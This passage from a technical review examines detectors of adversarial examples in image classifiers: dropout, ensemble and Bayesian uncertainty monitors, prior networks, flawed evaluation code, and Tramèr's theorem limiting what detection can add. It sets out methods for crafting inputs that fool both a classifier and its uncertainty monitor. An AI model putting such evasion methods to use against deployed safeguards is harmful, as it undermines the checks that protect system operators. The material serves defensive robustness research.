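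It is unclear how much of this is due to the detector. At a 25% false positive rate, BEYOND, a detector that compares an image with altered copies of itself in a large separate network, had a robust accuracy of 19.5% with the ordinary classifier and 93.2% with the adversarially trained one. At the same threshold, Yun and colleagues' detector rose from 44.5–54.3% to 94.0–95.4%. The gap between the two detectors shrank from at least 25 points to about one or two, which suggests that most of the robustness came from the classifier. The threshold also had little effect, since raising the false positive rate from 5% to 20% at λ = 1 increased robust accuracy by only 0.1 points. A robust accuracy of 93% is high enough to warrant an independent check, and Tramèr's proof that detection is nearly as hard as classification is one way to judge whether it is plausible.

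#### Other tests from 2026

Training a detector against joint attacks has not solved the problem so far. *Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) trained a verifier this way, but the verifier still accepted about 57% of the attacks that had fooled the classifier on CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of about 5%.

Detectors can also fail when an attack changes the image heavily. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered images so much that they became coloured noise, while the network kept its original label with a confidence near 1. On CIFAR-10, a second network not used in the attack recognized only 48.5% of the altered images. Softmax confidence flagged none of them, but a detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's internal features lie from those of typical training images, flagged them all. Borji then changed the attack to evade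 this detector too, and it did so without keeping the label any less often.

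## Uncertainty from dropout, ensembles and Bayesian networks

Carlini and Wagner attacked ten detection methods in 2017 and considered only one not completely broken. That method measures how much a network's answer varies when the defender switches off random parts of the network. Later proposals for uncertainty-based defences cited this result as a reason for optimism.

### Many predictions for one input

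Dropout normally switches off random units only during training, to keep a network from depending too heavily on any of them. Monte Carlo dropout keeps switching off random units after training, so T passes over the same image give T slightly different predictions.

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of one fixed set. This distribution, called the posterior, gives more probability to weights that fit the training data, and each pass draws a new set from it. Dropout approximates this sampling with little computation. An ensemble is several networks trained from different random starting points, each of which supplies one prediction.

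All three methods produce a list of probability vectors p₁, …, p_T, with average p̄. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, measured uncertainty by the variance of the list:

U = (1/T) Σ ‖pₜ‖² − ‖p̄‖²

Here ‖p‖² is the sum of the squared probabilities. U is 0 when every pass gives the same prediction.

Another common approach splits the entropy of the average prediction into two parts:

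H(p̄) = (1/T) Σ H(pₜ) + I

The first part is the average entropy of the individual passes, which is high when an image is ambiguous, such as a digit that could be a 1 or a 7. Researchers call this data noise, or aleatoric uncertainty. The remainder, I, is the mutual information between the label and the weights. It measures how much the passes disagree, and researchers call it model or epistemic uncertainty.

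The table works out both measures for two passes and two classes, cat and dog.

| Photograph of a cat | Pass 1 | Pass 2 | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Mutual information | Variance U |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambiguous image | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes disagree | 0.90, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.90 | 0.693 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.32 |
| After a joint attack | 0.04, 0.96 | 0.02, 0.98 | 0.135 | 0.133 | 0.002 | 0.0002 |

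In the second row, the squared probabilities of each pass sum to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, those of the average sum to 0.5, and the difference is 0.32. The entropy of the average is the same in the first two rows, so only the mutual information and the variance show the disagreement.

The third row shows the weakness of all these scores. Neither part of the entropy can be negative, so the mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the average. An attack that makes the average prediction confident therefore also removes the disagreement. The variance has a similar limit. The squared probabilities of one pass sum to at most 1, so if the average gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99, U is at most 1 − 0.99² = 0.0199. Carlini and Wagner used a threshold of 0.02 on handwritten digits, and a monitor with that threshold would accept such an answer.

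### The dropout test of 2017

Feinman and colleagues reasoned that attacks push an image into regions without training data, where the random versions of a network should disagree. They hoped uncertainty would also catch attacked images that land close to the training images of the wrong class, which their other proposed detector, density estimation, misses. A detector combining both signals, with 50 passes per image, reached an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST. Li and Gal (2017), in *Dropout Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks with Alpha-divergences*, also found that dropout uncertainty separated attacked images from ordinary ones, but cautioned that the problem needed much more research.

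Carlini and Wagner tested the dropout detector with 30 passes per image. It caught 96% of simple attacks on MNIST while rejecting fewer than 1% of ordinary digits. They also tested it against their own stronger label attack, which ignored the detector. It caught 75% of those attacks on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10, whereas most of the other detectors had done worse on CIFAR-10 than on MNIST.

They then added a class for rejected inputs, as they had for other detectors. They set its logit to (1 + U − τ) times the largest existing logit, where τ is the threshold, so this class has the largest logit whenever U exceeds τ. The detector still caught 60% of the images this attack produced.

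Carlini and Wagner traced this failure to the scale of the loss. U depends on probabilities, while the rest of the loss depends on logits. The slope of a probability p with respect to its logit is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but 0.001 at p = 0.999. The U term can therefore change scale by a factor of 250 during the search. They had avoided this problem with other detectors by using logits throughout. The formula also prevents the target class's logit from exceeding the "rejected" entry by much. U can't fall below 0, so with τ = 0.02 that entry is always at least 98% of the largest logit.

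Their next attack left U out altogether. They drew K networks, each with its own fixed selection of switched-off units, and minimized the average of the ordinary attack loss over all of them:

ℓ′(x′) = (1/K) Σⱼ ℓⱼ(x′)

If an image makes all of these networks give the same wrong label, it will probably fool the next randomly drawn network too, and the variance will be low. Each network's loss stops falling once the target class leads by κ, so networks already fooled by that margin contribute nothing to the gradient, and the search concentrates on the others.

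This attack succeeded 98% of the time. On MNIST, the average L2 change rose from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the point where people notice it. On CIFAR-10, it rose about fivefold, to 1.1, and people still could not see it. Carlini and Wagner describe 3.68 as the largest change that any of the ten defences required, but they report 3.81 for density estimation on MNIST. Dropout stands out because it also gave some protection on CIFAR-10, where density estimation gave none.

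### Where the extra distance comes from

Carlini and Wagner explain the extra distance by comparing dropout with a transfer attack. An attacker who doesn't know a network's parameters needs an image that fools many similar networks, and such images require larger changes. On CIFAR-10, a transferable example required a change about four times as large as an ordinary one did. An attacker who faces dropout knows the parameters but not the next random draw, so they have much the same problem.

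The attack on dropout transferred well. Carlini and Wagner built adversarial examples on one MNIST network, and 90% of them also worked on another trained on different data. Increasing the average change by 15%, to 4.23, raised this to 98%. They count it as a success for the defence that knowing the parameters gives the attacker almost no advantage.

A flat model shows why fooling many networks can take a larger change, however good the search. Suppose that each of K networks has a flat class boundary at distance 1 from the image, and that the directions to any two boundaries have cosine ρ. By symmetry, the shortest change that crosses all the boundaries is a multiple of the sum of the K directions, and its length is

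√(K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)).

With many networks, this approaches 1/√ρ. If the random networks are nearly identical, with ρ = 0.9, the attacker needs a change only about 5% larger. The 80% increase on MNIST corresponds to ρ = 0.31, and the fivefold increase on CIFAR-10 to ρ = 0.04. Real boundaries curve, so these cosines are only illustrative. The measured distances are also upper limits, because a better search might find smaller changes.

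Even a fivefold increase may not matter at the budgets researchers usually test. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so an L2 change of 1.1 spread evenly is about 0.02 per number, or five brightness levels. The common budget of 8/255 allows eight levels. A test at that budget could therefore show no protection from dropout, even though the smallest successful attack has become much larger.

### Which uncertainty to measure

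Smith and Gal (2018), in *Understanding Measures of Uncertainty for Adversarial Example Detection*, argued that entropy rises on any ambiguous image, including harmless ones, while mutual information should rise only where the network lacks data. They showed this by blending pairs of digits in two ways. When they mixed the pixels, which produces unnatural images, both measures rose. When they used a generative model to morph one digit into another through plausible intermediate shapes, entropy rose but mutual information stayed roughly constant. They also showed that Feinman and colleagues' variance is, up to a constant factor, the leading term of a series for the mutual information. In the two-pass example above, the variance is 0.32 and the mutual information is 0.368.

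They then tested both measures on photographs of cats and dogs, with 20 dropout passes and attacks that did not target the uncertainty. The table gives their results for a budget of 10 brightness levels.

| Attack | Labels changed, dropout off | Labels changed, dropout on | AUROC of entropy, dropout on | AUROC of mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step | 49% | 55% | 0.480 | 0.529 |
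| Ten or so repeated steps | 75% | 92% | 0.069 | 0.708 |
| Repeated steps with momentum | 76% | 91% | 0.053 | 0.661 |

Under the two iterative attacks, entropy was almost always lower on the attacked images than on the others, and only mutual information was of any use. Against the single-step attack, both measures performed close to chance. The attacks changed more labels with dropout on in these tests, although Smith and Gal concluded that dropout networks are harder to attack than ordinary ones.

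Even the modest result for mutual information did not survive a check of the code. Feng, Rudner and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Bayes*, found three errors:

- The network normalized its internal values using statistics of the current batch. Clean, attacked and noisy images went through in separate batches, so these statistics could give away the group.
- The set of harmless images included noisy ones, whose pixel values ran from 0 to 255. The code clipped them to between 0 and 1, which made them nearly identical and gave them very low uncertainty. This made attacked images look suspicious by comparison.
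- The attack applied the softmax function twice, which weakens gradients. With only two classes this should not change the direction of each step, so the other two errors probably mattered more.

After Feng and colleagues corrected the errors, rejecting the most uncertain images no longer raised accuracy, and mutual information had no advantage over entropy. They also built a stronger attack that first fooled the network with dropout off and then lowered the uncertainty with dropout on. This attack cut accuracy to 2% and evaded the detector.

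Smith and Gal had themselves found the likely reason for such failures. They mapped a digit classifier's uncertainty over a two-dimensional space of generated images and found "holes", regions where the images were nonsense but the network was confident. Dropout samples only weights close to one solution, so the random versions of the network can all make the same mistake. Combining several dropout networks trained from different starting points filled some of the holes.

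Gal and Smith also studied the ideal case in *Sufficient Conditions for Idealised Models to Have No Adversarial Examples* (2018). Their result applies to idealized models, so it does not protect a network whose uncertainty has holes, meaning regions where it is wrongly low. Grosse, Smith and colleagues credit that paper with an attack that finds meaningless images in such holes (*The Limitations of Model Uncertainty in Adversarial Settings*, 2018).

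### The price of low uncertainty

Grosse and colleagues measured how much a limit on uncertainty adds to the size of an attack. They looked for the smallest L2 change δ that met two conditions:

- the confidence in the wrong class exceeds 0.95;
- the uncertainty is no higher than on the original input.

They considered the uncertainty of Bayesian networks too irregular to search directly for adversarial examples, so they attacked a Gaussian process classifier, a Bayesian model whose uncertainty varies more smoothly. They then tested the resulting examples on Bayesian networks.

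They also ran the search without the second condition, the limit on uncertainty. For telling 3 from 8, the average change was 0.029 without the limit and 0.030 with it. For telling 1 from 9 it was 0.053 both times, and for spam emails it rose from 0.006 to 0.008 with the limit. So once an attack on digits had achieved high confidence in the wrong answer, keeping the uncertainty low required almost no additional change. The comparison doesn't show how much change high confidence itself requires, because both versions of the attack included that condition.

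The examples transferred to Bayesian networks, which often misclassified them with high confidence and low uncertainty. Examples that Grosse and colleagues built on an ordinary network fooled the Bayesian networks less often, and the Bayesian networks were usually uncertain when fooled. An attacker can therefore avoid an irregular uncertainty surface by building examples on a smoother model of a similar kind. The tasks had only two classes each, and the substitute was trained on just 750 examples, so the percentages may not carry over to larger classifiers.

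### Networks that output a distribution over predictions

A prior network needs only one pass. It outputs one positive number per class, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution, which describes how likely each possible probability vector is. With two classes, the outputs (50, 50) and (1, 1) both give an average prediction of 0.5 for each class. The output (50, 50) means the two classes are almost certainly about equally likely for that image, while (1, 1) gives a flat distribution, which means the model has almost no information about the image. Designers train the network to give flat distributions on unfamiliar images.

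*Prior Networks for Detection of Adversarial Attacks* compared prior networks with dropout on CIFAR-10. It measured the joint success rate, the share of attacks that both fooled the classifier and evaded the monitor, at the threshold where this rate equalled the false positive rate. Iterated attacks that were not designed to evade the monitor had joint success rates above 90% against dropout. Against a prior network trained partly on simple attacks, the rate peaked at 15%, so the monitor also rejected 15% of ordinary images at that point.

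The tests also included an attack designed to evade the monitor. It took the network's output for the clean image, swapped the values of the two most likely classes, and searched for an image that produced the swapped output. A perfect match would change the label without changing any uncertainty score. The attack reached the target class nearly 100% of the time on an ordinary network, but 45% of the time on a standard prior network and 40% on the prior network trained with attacks.

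This attack tries to reproduce the whole Dirichlet distribution, which is more than an attacker needs, because the monitor checks only whether one number is below a threshold. The 40% is therefore weak evidence about an attack that aims directly at a wrong label and low uncertainty, and the paper calls for tests with stronger attacks. Kopetzki, Charpentier and colleagues (2021) later attacked both the labels of Dirichlet-based models and their ability to recognize unfamiliar images. According to Feng and colleagues, those attacks broke that ability.

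### Randomness that hides gradients

A random network can also appear robust because the tester's attack is faulty, for example because it was built for a different network. Pang, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks Against Different Types of Attacks*, reported much higher robustness for a Bayesian network than for an ordinary one, but they generated the attacks against the ordinary one. Their test measures how well attacks transfer between networks, not how well a Bayesian network withstands attacks built for it.

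Other tests attacked the Bayesian network itself, but with gradients that were close to useless. *On the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks to Adversarial Attacks* (Bortolussi, Carbone and colleagues, 2022) extended a 2020 paper on why such networks should resist gradient attacks. According to the theory, with unlimited data, the gradients of the different weight samples cancel out at natural images. Feng and colleagues accept this theory but found that it did not explain the high robustness in the experiments. The table shows accuracy under attack on MNIST before and after they corrected the code. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) is a slow sampling method that approaches the exact posterior, and variational inference approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution.

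| Method | Attack | Originally reported | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | Single step | 96.0% | 11.6% |
| HMC | PGD, 40 steps | 97.0% | 2.2% |
| Variational inference | Single step | 93.6% | 51.5% |
| Variational inference | PGD, 40 steps | 93.8% | 0.07% |

The original numbers contain a warning sign. Forty steps should do more damage than one, but here they did slightly less.

Three faults combined to produce this result. One was that the networks' logits were so large that the gradient was exactly zero for many images. Feng and colleagues fixed this by dividing the logits by 100 while building the attack, then tested the resulting images on the unmodified network.

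The code also applied softmax twice. With ten classes, the second softmax reduces a probability of 1 to e/(e + 9), or 0.23. The loss therefore stays between 1.46 and 2.46, however wrong the prediction is.

The remaining fault is that the code averaged the gradients of the separate losses. The system's answer comes from the average prediction, so the attack should raise the loss of that average instead. Suppose there are two classes, and two passes give the correct one probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The slope of each separate loss with respect to the logits has size 1 − p, where p is the probability of the correct class. The wrong pass therefore gets nine times the weight of the right one, whereas the loss of the average weights both equally.

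Feng and colleagues found similar problems in a third defence, which added a penalty during training. Its designers had tested it with an attack that computed each gradient on a single random network and used a step size of at least 10,000, although pixel values run from 0 to 1.

To separate real robustness from hidden gradients, they recommend watching for gradients that shrink to zero, enlarging the perturbation budget until the attack succeeds, and attacking a fixed network drawn from the posterior. Carlini and Wagner's dropout result does better on these checks than the later claims. Their final attack had not stalled, since it almost always succeeded, and it still needed a larger change to the input.

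### Tests with corrected attacks

Feng and colleagues then ran their own tests of four ways to build a Bayesian network. At standard budgets, PGD cut accuracy below 7% for every method and dataset, much as it did for ordinary networks. At smaller budgets, Bayesian and ordinary networks did not differ significantly. These comparisons cover only the label, so they don't contradict the extra distance Carlini and Wagner measured for fooling the label and the uncertainty together.

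The joint attacks used a method named PGD+. It takes 40 steps to change the label, then 40 to lower the entropy, staying within the allowed budget around the original image throughout. This order helps because once the wrong class is ahead, lowering the entropy usually makes that class more dominant. PGD+ worked better than optimizing a weighted sum of the two goals.

Feng and colleagues measured detection on an equal mix of clean and attacked images. They rejected the most uncertain images first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all rejection rates. A random detector scores 50%. They give the best and worst possible scores as 87.5% and 12.5%, but this treats the curves of accuracy against rejection rate as straight lines. If the classifier is right on every clean image and wrong on every attacked one, the exact limits are (1 + log 2)/2 = 84.7% and (1 − log 2)/2 = 15.3%.

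The table shows the scores. The last two columns use unfamiliar images instead of attacked copies of familiar ones, with clothing for MNIST and house numbers for CIFAR-10. The attack on these images only lowers their uncertainty.

| Method | MNIST, label attack | MNIST, PGD+ | CIFAR-10, PGD+ | Unfamiliar images, MNIST | Unfamiliar images, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 63.2% | 60.2% | – | 47.2% | – |
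| Dropout | 24.6% | 27.3% | 19.7% | 20.0% | 15.3% |
| Variational inference on weights | 35.3% | 20.3% | 19.9% | 18.0% | 15.3% |
| Variational inference on functions | 38.8% | 17.5% | 20.1% | 15.5% | 15.2% |

On CIFAR-10, the attack on unfamiliar images, which showed house numbers, made detection about as bad as it can be. The monitor rejected nearly all the familiar images before it rejected any of the unfamiliar ones. On MNIST, an ordinary label attack was enough to make three of the four methods worse than random.

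HMC is the exception to Feng and colleagues' conclusion that every method failed, because its score of 60.2% on MNIST is better than random. PGD left only 0.6% of the labels correct, but HMC's uncertainty kept some information about which answers to distrust. More accurate Bayesian inference may make the uncertainty harder to attack, or the attack may have been too weak, since it drew only ten networks per step and Feng and colleagues did not try more. Neither explanation has been tested at a realistic size, because HMC is too slow for large networks and this one had about 100,000 parameters.

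### Raising and lowering uncertainty

Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025), in *Evasion Attacks Against Bayesian Predictive Models*, developed attacks that can push a Bayesian model's predictions towards any chosen distribution. An attacker can raise uncertainty by choosing a distribution that gives every class the same probability, or lower it by choosing one that gives all the probability to a single class. The attacks need only random samples from the model, and Arce and colleagues also adapted one of them to ensembles by treating each member as a sample.

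The experiment used a small Bayesian network, with two hidden layers of ten units each, trained to classify MNIST digits. The unfamiliar images were letters from A to J. Without an attack, the network was much more uncertain about letters than about digits. With an L2 budget of 0.5, raising the entropy on digits was easy and made the network nearly useless for telling digits from letters. Lowering the entropy on letters was harder, but at the same budget it also removed most of the difference in uncertainty.

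The asymmetry matches what Obadinma and colleagues found for ordinary image classifiers, where lowering confidence took fewer queries than raising it. An attacker can therefore make a monitor reject good inputs more easily than accept unfamiliar ones. But the asymmetry may hold only when the attacker is limited to small changes. Feng and colleagues made most of the networks they tested confident about unfamiliar images when they allowed each pixel of an MNIST-sized image to change by 0.3. That permits an L2 change of up to 0.3 × √784 = 8.4, which is about 17 times the limit Arce and colleagues used if both studies scaled pixels from 0 to 1.

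Uncertainty that comes from noise in the data can be harder to manipulate. Arce and colleagues fitted a Bayesian linear regression, which predicts a number, to 1,000 simulated examples with constant noise. The model learned its parameters so well that almost all the remaining uncertainty came from this noise, which an attacker can't affect by changing the input. With only ten training examples, the attacker could raise the uncertainty by moving inputs away from those examples. This protection doesn't extend to classifiers, because their data noise depends on the input and peaks near the class boundaries.

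Arce and colleagues also tested attackers with limited knowledge in two experiments, neither involving a classifier. On a network that rates wine from chemical measurements, an attacker who had the training data but guessed the wrong architecture did almost as well as one with full knowledge. In the simulated regression, however, an attacker with different data from the same source and a different prior could not raise the uncertainty at any budget.

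## A theorem on how much detection can add

Attacking a monitor can show that it fails, but not how much the best possible monitor would add. Tramèr proved a limit that covers every possible detector. Given a detector that withstands all changes up to a distance ε, one can build a classifier that withstands all changes up to ε/2 and never rejects an input.

### Risk with and without rejection

Let f be a classifier, x an ordinary input with the correct label y, and d a distance between inputs. The robust risk of f at distance ε is the share of ordinary inputs for which at least one allowed change produces a wrong label:

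R(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x′) ≠ y} ].

Here 1{…} is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over ordinary inputs.

A system with a detector has one more possible output, ⊥, which means "rejected". Its robust risk with detection is

R_det(ε) = E[ max over d(x, x′) ≤ ε of 1{f(x) ≠ y or f(x′) ∉ {y, ⊥}} ].

The system succeeds on an input only if it accepts the clean version with the correct label and, under every allowed change, either gives that label or rejects. A system that rejects everything therefore has a risk of 100%. Robust accuracy with detection is 1 minus this risk. If a system correctly answers 900 of 1,000 clean images, and an attacker can get a wrong answer accepted on 300 of those 900, its robust accuracy with detection is 60%.

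This definition treats the rejection of an attacked input as a success, so the theorem has no bearing on underconfidence attacks.

### From a detector to a classifier

The new classifier uses the detector-equipped system as a component. It takes an input x̂, which an attacker may have changed, and works as follows.

1. Run the system on x̂. If it accepts x̂, return its label.
2. If it rejects x̂, search all inputs within ε/2 of x̂ for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that input.
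3. If there is none, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the original system is robust at distance ε on an ordinary input x. It then accepts x with the correct label y and outputs either y or ⊥ on every input within ε of x. The attacker moves x to a point x̂ at most ε/2 away.

1. If the system accepts x̂, the label is y, because x̂ lies within ε of x.
2. If the system rejects x̂, the search can't come up empty, because x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and the system accepts it.
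3. The search may find a different accepted input x′. By the triangle inequality, d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε. The label of x′ is therefore also y.

The new classifier is right in every case, so its robust risk at ε/2 is no higher than the original system's robust risk with detection at ε. It is also at least as accurate on ordinary inputs, because it copies every label that the system accepts.

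For example, suppose the inputs are numbers, with a cat at 0 and a dog at 10. The system accepts numbers within 1 of either animal and rejects the rest, so a change of up to 8 cannot turn either animal into an accepted example of the other. If an attacker moves the cat to 4, the system rejects it. The new classifier searches from 0 to 8, finds accepted numbers only between 0 and 1, and outputs "cat".

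The same example shows why the distance has to shrink by half. A classifier that can't reject must give the number 5 some label, and that label is wrong for one of the two animals, so no such classifier withstands changes of 5 on both. A system that accepts only 0 and 10 withstands every change smaller than 10.

### Codes that detect and correct errors

Tramèr compares the construction to error-correcting codes, where the same factor of two appears. A simple code sends every bit three times, so the only valid codewords are 000 and 111. If one or two bits flip in transit, the result isn't a codeword, so the receiver can detect the error.

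The code can detect two errors but correct only one. The receiver corrects errors by picking the nearest codeword, a method called minimum distance decoding. If one flip turns 000 into 001, the nearest codeword is still 000, but if two flips turn it into 011, the receiver wrongly picks 111.

If a code can detect up to α errors, every two codewords are more than α apart, so a message with up to α/2 errors is closer to the original codeword than to any other. In the classifier, ordinary images correspond to codewords, the attacker's change to the errors, and the search for a nearby accepted image to decoding.

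### From a classifier to a detector

The reverse construction starts with a classifier that is robust at ε/2 and produces a detector that is robust at ε. The detector accepts the classifier's label for x̂ if every input within ε/2 of x̂ gets the same label, and rejects x̂ otherwise.

Suppose the classifier gives the correct label y everywhere within ε/2 of x, so the detector accepts x. Now suppose an attacker moves x by at most ε to a point x̂, which the classifier labels ŷ and the detector accepts. Because the detector accepts x̂, the classifier must give the label ŷ everywhere within ε/2 of x̂. The midpoint between x and x̂ lies within ε/2 of both, so its label is both y and ŷ. Therefore ŷ = y, and the classifier labels x̂ correctly.

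Tramèr states this result for any distance measure, but the proof requires a midpoint between two inputs. For the L2 and L∞ distances, the average of two images is a midpoint. The three-bit code has no midpoint between 000 and 111, and the result fails. A classifier that takes the majority bit withstands one flip, and so any change of up to 1.5, since flips come in whole numbers. If the result held, some detector would withstand three flips. No detector that accepts both codewords can do so, because three flips turn one codeword into the other.

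The reverse construction can also reject many clean images. If a classifier is right on 90% of clean images but robust at ε/2 on only 60%, the detector rejects the 30% that the classifier gets right but not robustly, so accuracy on clean images falls to 60%.

### What the theorem limits

The two constructions imply that, with unlimited computation and a distance that has midpoints, the best robust accuracy with detection against changes of size ε equals the best robust accuracy of a plain classifier at ε/2. Detection can therefore add at most the difference between the best plain robust accuracy at ε/2 and at ε. The best CIFAR-10 classifiers in Tramèr's comparison, from 2021, had robust accuracies of about 85% at 2/255 and 79% at 4/255. If these are the best possible, a detector could raise robust accuracy at 4/255 from 79% to at most 85%.

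The theorem allows a monitor to more than double the change an attacker needs to fool a given classifier. For example, a tiny change may be enough to fool an ordinary network, and a good detector might make the required change ten times as large. The theorem would then imply that someone could use the combined system to build a classifier far more robust than the original network. The fivefold increase that Carlini and Wagner measured for dropout on CIFAR-10 is therefore consistent with the theorem.

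Known limits on classifiers carry over to detectors. For some tasks, for instance, every classifier with high accuracy on ordinary inputs must have low robust accuracy at some distance ε. Detectors then face the same trade-off at 2ε. (The paper prints ε/2 here, but the construction gives 2ε.)

The theorem doesn't cover adversarial patches, where the attacker may change one block of pixels in any way. Tramèr points out that patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. Suppose an attacker changes a 5 × 5 block in one corner of a 32 × 32 image, and the search then changes another 5 × 5 block in the opposite corner. The smallest block that covers both changes is the whole image. A detector that withstands 10 × 10 patches may accept such an image with a wrong label, so the last step of the proof fails.

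### The cost of the search

The main objection to the theorem is that nobody could run the classifier it constructs. At ε/2 = 4/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image can take up to nine values, which gives about 10²⁹³¹ images to search. Gradient descent may find an accepted image much faster, but with a neural network it isn't guaranteed to find one. Detection might therefore be much easier than classification for any system that has to answer in a reasonable time.

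Tramèr replies that robustness seems to be limited more by a lack of data than by a lack of computation. The construction reuses a trained detector and needs no further training examples, so a detector that beats the best classifiers would imply an equally large advance in learning from limited data. For one artificial task, researchers have proved that greater robustness requires more examples, however much computing power is available. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training can reach 100% robust accuracy on the training images, so the difficulty is achieving the same on new images.

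This reply depends on what researchers know how to do now. For some artificial tasks, robust classifiers exist but take too much computation to find, and Tramèr leaves open whether extra computation could make image classifiers more robust. A surprisingly good detector may therefore still be possible, but the proof shows that it deserves as much scrutiny as a classifier with the same robust accuracy at half the distance.

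### Fourteen published claims

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. Many of their designers reported only how often the detector rejected ordinary images and how often it missed attacks. For these, he added the false positive rate, the miss rate and the classifier's ordinary error rate to get an upper bound on the robust risk. A CIFAR-10 detector by Raghuram and colleagues, for example, had rates of 20%, 19% and 5%, which implies a robust accuracy with detection of at least 56%. The sum may count some images twice, so the claimed robust accuracy could be higher.

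For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any known at the time. Miller and colleagues claimed 75% accuracy for their detector against L2 changes of 2.9, while the best classifier reached only 30% against changes half that size (1.45). The exceptions were the detectors by Roth and colleagues and by Jha and colleagues. The table shows a selection of the detectors.

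| Detector | Images | ε | Claimed accuracy with detection at ε | Best classifier at ε/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.9 (L2) | at least 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 (L2) | at least 56% | 10% |
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 (L2) | at least 43% | 36% |
| Roth and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 (L∞) | at least 66% | 79% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 1.0 (L2) | at least 67% | 54% |
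| Hendrycks and Gimpel | ImageNet | 10/255 (L∞) | at least 76% | 30% |
| Jha and colleagues | ImageNet | 2/255 (L∞) | at least 30% | 55% |

Most of these designers had tested only fixed attacks, whereas the theorem concerns the worst allowed change. Some had tried adaptive attacks that were probably too weak. On handwritten digits, Raghuram and colleagues reported that their detector caught at least 95% of adaptive attacks with L2 changes of up to 8.9. But the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit is much smaller, so an attacker allowed changes this large could usually replace the image with a genuine picture of another digit, which no detector could recognize as an attack.

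Certified defences come with a proof that no allowed change succeeds, so a weak attack can't inflate their results. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier in the comparison had a robust accuracy of 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255. When both distances were doubled, the figures were 33% at 8/255 for the classifier and 32% at 16/255 for the detector. At a fixed budget of 8/255, rejection therefore added four points, from the classifier's 33% to the detector's 37%.

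The close match is suggestive, but it doesn't follow from the theorem. Extra computation helps with certification, since anyone with unlimited time could certify a robust classifier by checking every allowed change to an input.

### Checking a recent detector

Yun and colleagues' detector is an example of what the check can reveal before anyone designs an adaptive attack. With the threshold set to reject 5% of clean images, their system accepted and correctly labelled 88.7% of clean CIFAR-10 images. A PGD attack that ignored the detector, with a budget of 8/255, got past the system on 0.7% of images. If no attack could do better, the robust accuracy with detection would be at least 88.0%.

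The theorem would then give a classifier with 88% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 79% for the best classifier of 2021. Yet the underlying network was not trained against attacks, and PGD alone reduced its accuracy to zero. AutoAttack got past the system on 11.1% of images, which still implies a classifier with at least 77.6% robust accuracy. Either implied accuracy would be a reason to suspect that the attacks were too weak.

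The joint attacks confirm the suspicion. The strongest of them failed on 20.7% of the images that the network labels correctly when clean, which make up 92.5% of all images. Over all images, robust accuracy with detection is therefore at most 19.2%, and false positives could lower it to 14.2%. A classifier with that robust accuracy at 4/255 would be unremarkable.

The version with an adversarially trained classifier is harder to judge. Its robust accuracy of 93.3% needs the same conversion: if the classifier is right on a share c of clean images, the robust accuracy with detection is at most 0.933c. False positives can lower it by up to five points. The table gives the converted figure for three values of c.

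| Classifier's accuracy on clean images | Highest possible accuracy with detection at 8/255 | Lowest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74.6% | 69.6% |
| 85% | 79.3% | 74.3% |
| 90% | 84.0% | 79.0% |

The result would clearly exceed the 79% from 2021 only if the classifier's clean accuracy were above 90%. Even then, the result might not be suspicious, because classifiers may have improved since 2021. After conversion, the 93.3% may be no better than a good classifier could achieve at half the distance.

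In another test, Yun and colleagues paired the detector with a classifier that had a robust accuracy of 55.9% on its own. The combination reached 83.1%, but this figure counts every rejected attack as a success, even on images that the classifier gets wrong without an attack. If 10% of clean images were misclassified and another 5% rejected, the robust accuracy with detection could be as low as 68%.

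### Attackers who can send any input

Tramèr's theorem applies to small changes to an ordinary input. Gluch and Goldwasser (2025), in *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, allow the attacker to send any input and instead limit each side's data and computation. The defender publishes a trained model, the attacker studies it and sends an input, and the defender responds.

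The theorem compares two kinds of defence. In a defence by detection, the published model's answer stands unless the defender flags the input. In a defence by mitigation, the defender can also compute a new answer after seeing the input.

Gluch and Goldwasser proved that, for classification, a defence by detection exists if and only if a defence by mitigation exists. A defence by detection already counts as mitigation, with the model's own answer used as the new answer. To turn mitigation into detection, the defender computes the new answer and flags the input if the two answers differ. An input has only one correct label, so the answers must differ whenever the model is wrong and the new answer is right. False alarms are rare if the model and the mitigation are both accurate. If the model errs on 2% of ordinary inputs and the mitigation on 3%, they disagree on at most 5%. This conversion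 doesn't need the enormous search in Tramèr's construction.

In a revised version of the paper, Gluch and Goldwasser proved that every binary classification task that a sufficiently small program can learn has either a transferable attack or a fixed defence. A transferable attack produces inputs that all weaker defenders often get wrong and can't tell apart from ordinary ones. A fixed defence uses a model and flagging rule chosen in advance. Against any weaker attacker, it either answers most of the attacker's inputs correctly or flags them at a different rate from ordinary inputs.

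The stronger side needs roughly the square of the weaker side's computing resources. The proof treats the contest as a game between all small attacking programs and all small defending programs, in which one side must have a good strategy that mixes a limited number of its programs. If each program has size about √S and the mixture contains about √S of them, the whole strategy has size about S.

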